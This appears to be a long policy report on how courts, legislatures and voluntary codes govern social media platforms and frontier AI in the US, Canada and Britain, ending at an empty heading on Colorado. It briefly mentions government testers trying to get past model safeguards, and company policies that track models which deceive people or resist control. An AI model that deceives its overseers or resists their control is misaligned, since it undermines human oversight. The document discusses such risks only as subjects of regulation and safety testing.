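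Republicans and Democrats have proposed dozens of bills to narrow Section 230, and the Supreme Court had a chance to narrow it in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State attacks on Paris in 2015. Her family argued that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos, and that a recommendation is the platform's own act, not a user's post. At the hearing in February 2023, Justice Elena Kagan said the nine justices were not the greatest experts on the internet and suggested leaving the question to Congress.

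In May 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. In a companion case about Twitter, the justices held unanimously that hosting and recommending Islamic State material did not amount to aiding an attack. The Gonzalez family's claim against Google failed for much the same reason, so the court did not need to interpret Section 230.

The Kids Online Safety Act, which senators first introduced in 2022, would regulate platform design rather than individual posts. It would impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to take reasonable care that features such as autoplay and recommendations don't contribute to harms like eating disorders or compulsive use by minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

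The House passed its own package by 267 to 117 in June 2026. The package omits the duty of care, which senators consider essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports the same disagreement. A Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's version on 5 August, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). The two chambers have until January 2027 to agree.

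Plaintiffs' lawyers found a way around Section 230 by suing over how companies had built their products instead of what users posted. In an early success in 2021, a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a filter that displayed the user's speed. Their sons had died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour while one of them used the filter. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim didn't depend on any message.

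A second federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. The Supreme Court had recently treated a platform's choices about what to show as the platform's own expression. According to the Mass Law Blog, the appeals court therefore concluded that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, and that Section 230 didn't apply because it covers only other people's speech. The same argument may also help platforms, because a court could still reject a claim on the ground that the First Amendment protects a company's own speech.

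On 10 April 2026 the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts became the first state high court to decide whether Section 230 bars claims that a company designed its platform to addict children. It unanimously allowed the state's suit against Meta to go ahead because the state did not seek to hold Meta liable for its users' content, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026).

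By then two juries had already found against Meta. The money at stake grew quickly during the year.

| Case | Decision | Sum | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | jury verdict against Meta and YouTube, March 2026 | $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages | both companies appealed in July |
| New Mexico, child safety | jury verdict in March, judge's order in August | $375 million and then $567 million | Meta said it would appeal |
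| State attorneys general, federal court | settlement, 26 August | up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed | none, since Meta agreed to it |
| New Mexico, privacy | jury verdict in September, judgment in October | $25 billion | Meta said it would appeal |

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., blamed a childhood addiction to social media for aggravating her mental health problems. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, and the judge denied a new trial in June. The damages are tiny for companies of this size, but the verdict could influence thousands of similar suits.

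New Mexico sued Meta under a 1970 consumer protection law. The jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of Instagram and Facebook and exposed young users to sexual exploitation and mental harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August the judge added $567 million, most of it for treating young people, and ordered Meta to improve age checks and limit the hours minors can spend on its platforms. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained that the law was not written with companies of this size in mind. The law's penalties would have totaled $3 billion instead of $375 million if lawmakers had adjusted them for inflation, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

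The largest agreement came eight days into a federal trial in California. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that nearly every state joined it and that the judge approved it the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta's apps will by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also hide like counts from minors, offer them a feed that doesn't rely on personal data and pay for an independent auditor.

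Meta will pay about $5 billion of the total only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become subject to equivalent duties and payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The daily limit would then also fall to one hour. Without this clause, teenagers who reach Meta's limit might switch to TikTok. The clause addresses the free-rider problem that weakens voluntary codes, but it gives Meta's competitors no incentive to accept the terms.

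The October judgment concerned privacy rather than design. It arose from the use of Facebook profile data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, for targeted advertising in the 2016 election. The jury counted more than 43 million violations of state law, and the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). Meta called the suit an attempt to impose "a tax on speech".

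### Courts as makers of rules

During these waits, courts got results that the codes and unfinished bills did not. Britain's interim codes were not binding. The California settlement changes default settings for every American teenager on Instagram, and the states can go to a judge if Meta breaks its promises. Courts can also compensate people. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, so K.G.M. could not have used it to claim damages even if it had passed in 2022.

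Trials also make facts public. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, was the first witness in the federal trial, and the states' case drew on internal documents about harm to teenagers. Legislative committees can also summon witnesses, but they rarely obtain so many of a company's files. A settlement ends this disclosure. The states must apparently keep the auditor's reports confidential, according to one researcher whom Bansal and Hendrix quoted, so parents may never learn how well the new limits work.

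According to the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta*, the attorneys general began investigating in 2021. They sued in 2023 and settled in 2026. An Instagram user who was 13 when the investigation began was an adult by the time of the settlement and gets none of the new protections. New Mexico won its privacy judgment eight years after Cambridge Analytica went out of business. Litigation was no faster than legislation in these examples, though it produces an enforceable result more often than American technology bills do.

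Court rules also have gaps that a general statute could close. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the settlement applies only in the United States and mostly for ten years. It doesn't cover infinite scroll, which loads new posts endlessly, and Béjar objected that it leaves Meta to define harm. These gaps exist because two parties were bargaining over one company's products. Brazil's court avoided part of the problem by issuing a thesis that applies to all platforms, but that thesis is very close to a statute.

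Critics say that judges are changing laws that only legislators may change. Eric Goldman argues in his blog post *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the Massachusetts ruling severely limits Section 230 in that state, or perhaps eliminates it. If almost any harm from content can be redescribed as harm from the design that delivered it, little remains of the protection Congress enacted. Defenders reply that Congress shielded platforms only from liability for other people's words, so they can still be liable for their own engineering.

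Whether courts can assess a platform's design without judging anyone's speech depends on the feature. They can do so for a speed filter or a 2 a.m. notification, which can do harm whatever users post. Recommendations are harder to separate from speech because the same algorithm may produce a feed of cooking videos or a feed of self-harm videos. For claims about recommendations, Goldman's worry is serious, and juries are being asked to draw a line that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has drawn.

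After the Supreme Court's restraint in *Gonzalez*, lower courts still had to decide the cases before them, so in practice state judges and local juries set the policy rather than Congress. The results vary widely. One judge in New Mexico, a state of about two million people, awarded more than twice the guaranteed payments that nearly all the states together had secured from Meta two months earlier. An appeals court may reduce the award, but until then a company can hardly predict what a violation will cost.

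Brazil's judges went further than the American ones because they declared a clear rule inadequate and replaced it. They argue that the constitution obliges them to protect rights when a statute does not, and that Congress can displace their rules with an ordinary law at any time. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the same court would review any law restoring the old Article 19, and it has already held that such a rule protects rights too little.

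The American settlement avoids this difficulty because no judge had to reinterpret anything, but it was made without public comment. Attorneys general and Meta's lawyers negotiated terms that affect the daily schedule of millions of teenagers, and the judge approved them within a day. The FTC, by contrast, invites public comment before it makes a privacy settlement final. Most state attorneys general are elected, which gives the agreement some democratic basis, but teenagers had no say and their parents learned the terms only after the deal was done.

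Court pressure can also make legislation more likely. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media attributed Meta's decision to settle partly to bills pending in California, so pressure from courts and legislatures was already combining. Meta now has limits on its American products that its competitors mostly lack. Like the carmakers of the 1960s, which faced stricter rules in some states than in others, it should be more willing to accept a national law if the law is as strict on TikTok and YouTube and ends suits like New Mexico's.

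## Voluntary AI codes in Canada, Britain and the United States, 2022–2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no regulator in Canada, Britain or the United States had the power to inspect a general-purpose AI model before its release. Car regulators could order recalls, and state prosecutors later used consumer law against Instagram, but for AI models the three governments first asked companies for voluntary commitments.

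### Canada's bill and its missing definitions

Canada proposed an AI law before it had a voluntary code. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have applied mainly to "high-impact" AI systems. Companies responsible for these systems would have had to look for and reduce risks of harm and biased results, monitor whether their measures worked, and publish a plain-language description of each system. They would also have had to tell the minister if a system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

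The minister could have ordered an audit or made a company stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The maximum fine would have been C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, rising to C$25 million or 5 percent for the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm.

The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, along with the details of risk assessment, record-keeping and most penalties. In March 2023 the government estimated that writing the regulations would take about two years after the bill passed. Members of Parliament therefore had to vote on the rules without seeing most of their content, and companies did not have enough detail to prepare.

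Critics had other objections. The minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also have enforced the act, through a commissioner inside the same ministry. The act did not cover federal departments. It defined harm as injury or loss to individuals, which left out damage to a community or to elections. Many civil society groups wanted the government to withdraw this part of Bill C-27 and start again.

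In November 2023 the government sent the committee amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system, including systems used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose models. The amendments addressed some of the criticism, but they came 17 months after the bill, and the committee had to reopen questions it had already heard evidence on. The bill lapsed in January 2025 before the committee finished.

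### Canada's stopgap code

The Canadian government launched its *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management of Advanced Generative AI Systems*, which has six aims, in September 2023.

| Aim | Example of what signatories promise |
|---|---|
| Accountability | manage risks systematically, and use outside audits before releasing a system to the public |
| Safety | assess how people could misuse the system |
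| Fairness | check training data for bias |
| Transparency | offer a free way to detect AI-generated audio and images |
| Human oversight | monitor the system after release and keep a record of incidents |
| Robustness | test the system against attacks |

Early signatories included the AI developer Cohere, BlackBerry, OpenText and the telecoms company Telus. More than 40 organisations had signed by March 2025, but many were banks, consultancies or other companies that use AI rather than build advanced models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were not among the launch signatories, although their models were the ones most Canadians used. Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, publicly refused to sign and said that Canada needed more builders, not more referees.

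There is no good evidence that the code changed what signatories did. They did not have to report on their progress, no public body checked them, and no one appears to have compared them with similar companies that did not sign. Several measures, such as testing against attacks, were already normal practice at serious developers. The code was meant to precede a law, but it outlasted the bill. In 2025, after the bill had died, the government published a guide for companies that use AI systems.

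### What governs AI in Canada now

Canada regulates AI mostly through older laws and provincial rules. The federal privacy statute dates from 2000, and the privacy commissioner cannot fine a company for breaking its main rules. Quebec's stricter privacy law has, since September 2023, required organisations to tell people when a machine alone makes a decision about them and to explain the decision on request. Since January 2026, Ontario has required larger employers to disclose in job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants. Federal departments have their own directive on automated decisions, and banks will have to follow new guidance on the risks of their models from May 2027.

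Ordinary liability law also applies. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal held the airline liable, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But a claim that small gives a model developer little reason to test more carefully.

A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 drew attention to the rules companies set for themselves. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the year before but decided the case did not meet its own threshold for telling the police. It later promised to contact the police more readily. When Canada joined an international declaration on AI safety, a critic quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggested asking the families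 in Tumbler Ridge how well voluntary standards work.

Mark Carney's government has since moved towards a narrower law. Bill C-34, an online safety bill from June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", lower the risk of harmful content and have a protocol for users in crisis, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The bill does not cover whether a new model is safe to release. Wyatt Tessari L’Allié of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada called the bill an important first step but said that its effect would depend on the details. In September, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised that Canada's technology regulator would have the power to enforce its rules (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator*).

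### Britain's promised bill

Britain initially decided against an AI law. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and privacy, to apply the principles in their own fields. The principles had no statutory force and gave regulators no new powers.

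In its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to legislate. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee accepted that regulating by sector was right, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers they needed.

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. In the King's Speech two weeks later, the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a 2025 bill would turn the companies' voluntary agreements into law.

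The British government never introduced its AI bill. Early in 2025 the press reported that ministers were holding it back, partly to avoid a clash with the new Trump administration. By June, Kyle was planning a broader bill for the next session that would also deal with copyright, after a bitter fight in Parliament over whether developers could train models on creative works without permission. Adding copyright gave the bill more opponents, much as combining an AI act with privacy reform had held up the privacy reform in Canada. The King's Speech in May 2026 again contained no AI bill.

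Britain's AI bill has been pending for more than two years without a published draft, so companies could not comply with it in advance. They still had reason to keep ministers satisfied with the voluntary arrangement, which consisted mainly of testing new models.

### Testing models by consent

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Leading companies agreed there that governments should help test new models before and after release.

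1. A company gives AISI staff access to a nearly finished model. It may also provide a version without the usual safeguards, so that testers can see what the model is able to do.
2. Staff measure dangerous abilities, for example by setting the model hacking tasks or asking it for help with biological and chemical weapons. They also try to get past its safeguards.
3. AISI reports its findings to the company and suggests improvements.
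4. The company decides whether to make them and when to release the model. AISI publishes only some of the results.

Developers had reportedly refused to give AISI access to some models despite the Bletchley agreement, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. MPs on the science committee asked the government to name any developer that did not submit its models, Wired-Gov reported. Publishing the names would have put some pressure on companies without a new law.

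Access later improved, and AISI became one of the world's most respected testing bodies. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, all "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to a ministerial answer in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Another answer, in the department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave the same figure six months later. The figure is a poor measure of coverage because it includes tests done after release and does not show how many important models AISI missed or how long its staff had with each one.

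Voluntary testing gives companies free expert help and a reputation for openness. It is also more flexible than a statutory procedure because testers can change their methods as fast as models change. But a company has most reason to refuse testing, or to allow only a few days for it, when it expects a bad result or is racing a competitor to release, and AISI can then do nothing. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its public commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a detailed safety report, but they could not enforce those commitments.

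### Two parliamentary committees ask for a law

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI law. It had collected more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings since July 2025, according to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Most of the report's examples were of AI already in use, such as software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for discipline or creates fake sexual images of women.

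The committee found that British laws mostly apply when somebody uses an AI system. A bank or employer is therefore responsible for harm that it may be unable to detect, while the system's developer often is not responsible. According to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators cannot test systems before release or block one that is too dangerous. The committee wanted a law that bans some uses, requires approval for others and creates a single AI regulator with the power to punish companies. This is close to the EU's approach and has the same main difficulty, deciding in advance what counts as high risk.

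The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on frontier AI. It opened its inquiry in October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then questioned current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). On 18 November it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in British rules:

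1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. The state has no legal power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containing and using models inside a company are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The state cannot restrict or halt the use of a model.
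8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Voluntary testing partly fills the third and fifth gaps, at least for companies that take part. A better code could also improve incident reporting. But no code can give the state a power of entry or a power to stop a deployment, and those powers matter most when a company and its testers disagree. The committee made the same point about AISI, which is not a regulator and cannot act if its assessment differs from the company's.

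The first gap may be the hardest to fill. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), written for the House of Commons Library, notes that experts still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A power to halt a model needs a standard for when to use it, and Parliament would have to choose one before the experts agree.

The committee thought one statute would not be enough and wanted targeted laws, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It acknowledged that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. Seven of its 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party, so the pressure did not come only from the opposition.

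### The government's answer

British ministers defended the existing approach through most of 2026. When asked in the House of Commons in May whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government pointed to rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

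Narayan went further at the Labour conference that autumn and argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it lacked the data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. Narayan did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quoted the lawyer John Buyers, who said that the copyright claim overstated English law. Training on unlicensed works is not banned, but it exposes a developer to a lawsuit from the owners, and the law does not affect models that companies train abroad. After accepting that there was no evidence of training in Britain, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had unlawfully trained a model on its pictures.

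Meanwhile, in October the government proposed adding AI powers to a narrower bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. A developer could fall under the bill if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith, who opposes the clause, complained that Parliament would have about one day to examine it. The clause would partly fill the second gap on the committee's list, though through rules on cyber security rather than on AI safety more broadly.

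Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, changed the government's tone on 30 November. He read senior MPs part of a letter from AISI, which warned that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to control it but stressed how uncertain this was. He also proposed four principles: people must be able to control AI and intervene, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve the public good. In the exchange, reproduced in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he suggested that the experts might work inside the companies.

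These principles overlap with several of the committee's ten gaps. The government wants other countries to agree on them in a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027, and until then it is asking companies to be open and offering them AISI's help, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a national AI bill, and accepted that the cyber bill does not cover the wider problem. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government had no timetable for an AI bill and had replied to the human rights committee on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. The reply had been due on 14 November, and a joint letter published by the Open Rights Group (2026) on 1 December still complained that no reply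 had appeared.

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The first claim is hard to accept, since the EU and some American states have already passed laws on frontier models. The second has some support from research Smith cited by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU.

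Those figures suggest that if Britain had rules like the EU's, perhaps four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. This estimate is rough, because companies also delay releases for commercial reasons and a British law could be much narrower than the EU's. Even a small delay might matter for cyber defence, where defenders need the best models as early as attackers get them.

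### The White House commitments

The United States also started with promises. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities, with help from outside experts, before releasing them
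- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- do research on risks to society
- use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the code was a stopgap, although Congress had not agreed on a bill. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best ones of mid-2023, and companies could decide how much testing was enough. The FTC could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception, but it is not known to have brought a case over these commitments.

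*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, uses a detailed scoring scheme to measure how well the 16 companies kept the eight commitments. Companies earned points only for conduct the researchers could confirm from public information. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

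These scores depend as much on what companies disclose as on what they do. A company may protect its model weights well but say little about it, partly because details would help thieves. The study also cannot show what companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI, for example, had already hired outside experts to test GPT-4 and published a long account of its risks in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement.

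Researchers at Stanford and other universities also grade developers, in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on how much they disclose about their data, models and effects. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in late 2025. The researchers had changed some of the questions by then, so part of the fall may come from a stricter test. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter rules on AI, gave no company more than a C+ for safety, or more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people.

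Some lapses were obvious without a score. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, then among the strongest models, without a safety report, and did not publish one until August. In March 2025, weeks after Trump returned to office, Anthropic removed the page on the White House commitments from its website. It later said it still stood by the commitments.

### Safety policies the companies wrote themselves

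Companies made their most specific promises in their own safety policies. These policies list abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and state what protections the company must have in place before it continues. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions.

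At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies by February 2025 and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. Ten had published a policy by late 2025, but the French developer Mistral was among those that had not. Musk's xAI published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

Several companies then revised their policies.

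| Company | Date | Added | Weakened or made conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | clearer thresholds and internal checks | may lower safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | advice on security levels, and checks for models that deceive people | may follow its own rules only if other developers adopt similar ones |
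| OpenAI | April 2025 | reports on whether safeguards are sufficient | no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk, and may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | | security no longer has to stop some insiders who already have access to systems that handle the weights |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | thresholds for harmful manipulation, and risks from models that resist control | |
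| Anthropic | February 2026 | regular risk reports and a public plan of safety goals | drops the promise to pause on its own |

Under its new clause, OpenAI could relax a safeguard only after confirming that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledging the change and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for users instead.

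Anthropic's 2026 revision was the largest. The company had promised to halt if its safeguards were not ready, whatever others did. Under the revision, it would consider a delay mainly if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that no company could achieve some of the strictest security measures alone, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

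### Did the promises shrink with the threat of a law?

The timing partly fits the idea that companies restrain themselves to prevent a law. In 2023 Congress was holding hearings on AI and the White House was preparing an executive order. In January 2025 President Trump revoked that order, and federal rules for AI became much less likely. In April 2025 OpenAI made its safeguards conditional on what its rivals did, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

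Other dates do not match the threat of federal legislation as well. Anthropic introduced its clause about rivals in October 2024, before the presidential election, although California's governor had just vetoed a state safety bill. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI first published policies or drafts in February 2025, after the federal threat had faded, because they had promised in Seoul to do so. Google DeepMind was still adding risks to its policy in September 2025.

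Companies also kept some promises that were expensive to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent in July. No federal law required either company to do this. Fear of lawsuits or a public disaster, or sincere concern among staff, explains these decisions better than the threat of a bill. But Anthropic had narrowed its security rule eight days before its safeguards took effect.

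Better evidence could justify some revisions. In 2023 companies were writing rules for models that did not exist, so they were bound to get details wrong, and a threshold that testers cannot measure is of little use. But evidence about risk does not explain the clauses on rivals, because a competitor's recklessness does not make a model safer if it is more dangerous than expected. The companies argue that stopping alone would sacrifice their position without much reducing the danger to the world.

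This argument about competition has become stronger as AI models have improved. Anthropic gave up nothing by promising to pause in 2023, when its models were far from the thresholds. By 2026 they were close enough that the same promise might have required it to stop while OpenAI and Google continued. Theoretical models of free-riding predict this problem.

The decline of federal regulation still mattered, mainly because it made rules that bound every company look unlikely, and less because companies no longer had a bill to stop. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would serve as a model for such rules. Without them, a strict promise would restrict Anthropic but not its rivals. Companies that think this way should welcome rules that bind everyone equally, and Burnham told MPs that some people in the leading laboratories had said that governments needed to intervene.

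State law may also have influenced the wording of the policies. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, and in June the federal government began its own review scheme for new models. A company that can be penalized for breaking its published policy has a reason to promise less, just as websites without a privacy policy once ran less risk from the FTC than websites with one. This would also explain why reports multiplied in 2025 and 2026 while the promise to pause disappeared, since a company can be surer of publishing a report on time than of keeping that promise.

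## State frontier AI laws and the federal bills, 2024–2026

The California legislature passed the state's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Besides publishing a safety policy, developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power.

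Large AI companies fought SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a report from outside experts, which was published in June 2025 and recommended transparency. Wiener also wrote a less demanding bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, although it too applied only to the largest models.

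Legislators in New York and California both tried to require outside reviews of AI models but dropped the requirement before the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington research group. None of the later state bills in the comparison kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. CSIS concluded that the strictest proposals failed, while moderate ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

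### Three laws that passed

The laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserve their heaviest duties for "large" developers, which in California means those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They define a catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

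A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces such risks, protects its model weights and decides when to use a model inside the company. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they too must publish a report when they release a new model.

The main differences are in the following table, which draws largely on a comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

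| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | not yet in force in mid-2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | optional, but the company must disclose whether it used outside evaluators | same as California | compulsory every year for large developers |
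| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | yes, with an anonymous internal channel | none | yes, with an anonymous internal channel |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the final law. It would have barred releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

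Illinois went further than the others by making audits compulsory, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and have "demonstrated competence", but it gives no state agency explicit power to define either. Unless a regulator can reject bad auditors, a developer that hires a lenient one risks little beyond a possible lawsuit after something goes wrong.

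### What companies published under SB 53

The leading developers already had safety policies when SB 53 took effect, so most had little new to write. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. Having two documents lets a company set ambitious goals in the voluntary one without risking a fine for missing them, and limit the compliance framework to what the law requires.

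SB 53 doesn't specify how much detail a framework needs. To comply, Elon Musk's xAI produced what Bullock called a "barebones" document that describes its practices in cursory, general terms. Bullock saw no realistic way for California to demand more. Musk has often warned that superintelligence could threaten human existence, so the document's brevity doesn't mean he thinks the risks are small.

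Critics can more easily accuse a company of breaking its own framework when the framework is detailed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

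SB 53 repeats part of the FTC's old problem with website privacy policies, because a company can reduce its risk by promising less. The law does require every large developer to have a framework and follow it. It also makes companies report serious incidents, which none of them could previously be fined for hiding. But California can't set a minimum standard for the framework, so it has to accept whatever a company chooses to promise.

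### Colorado's postponed act

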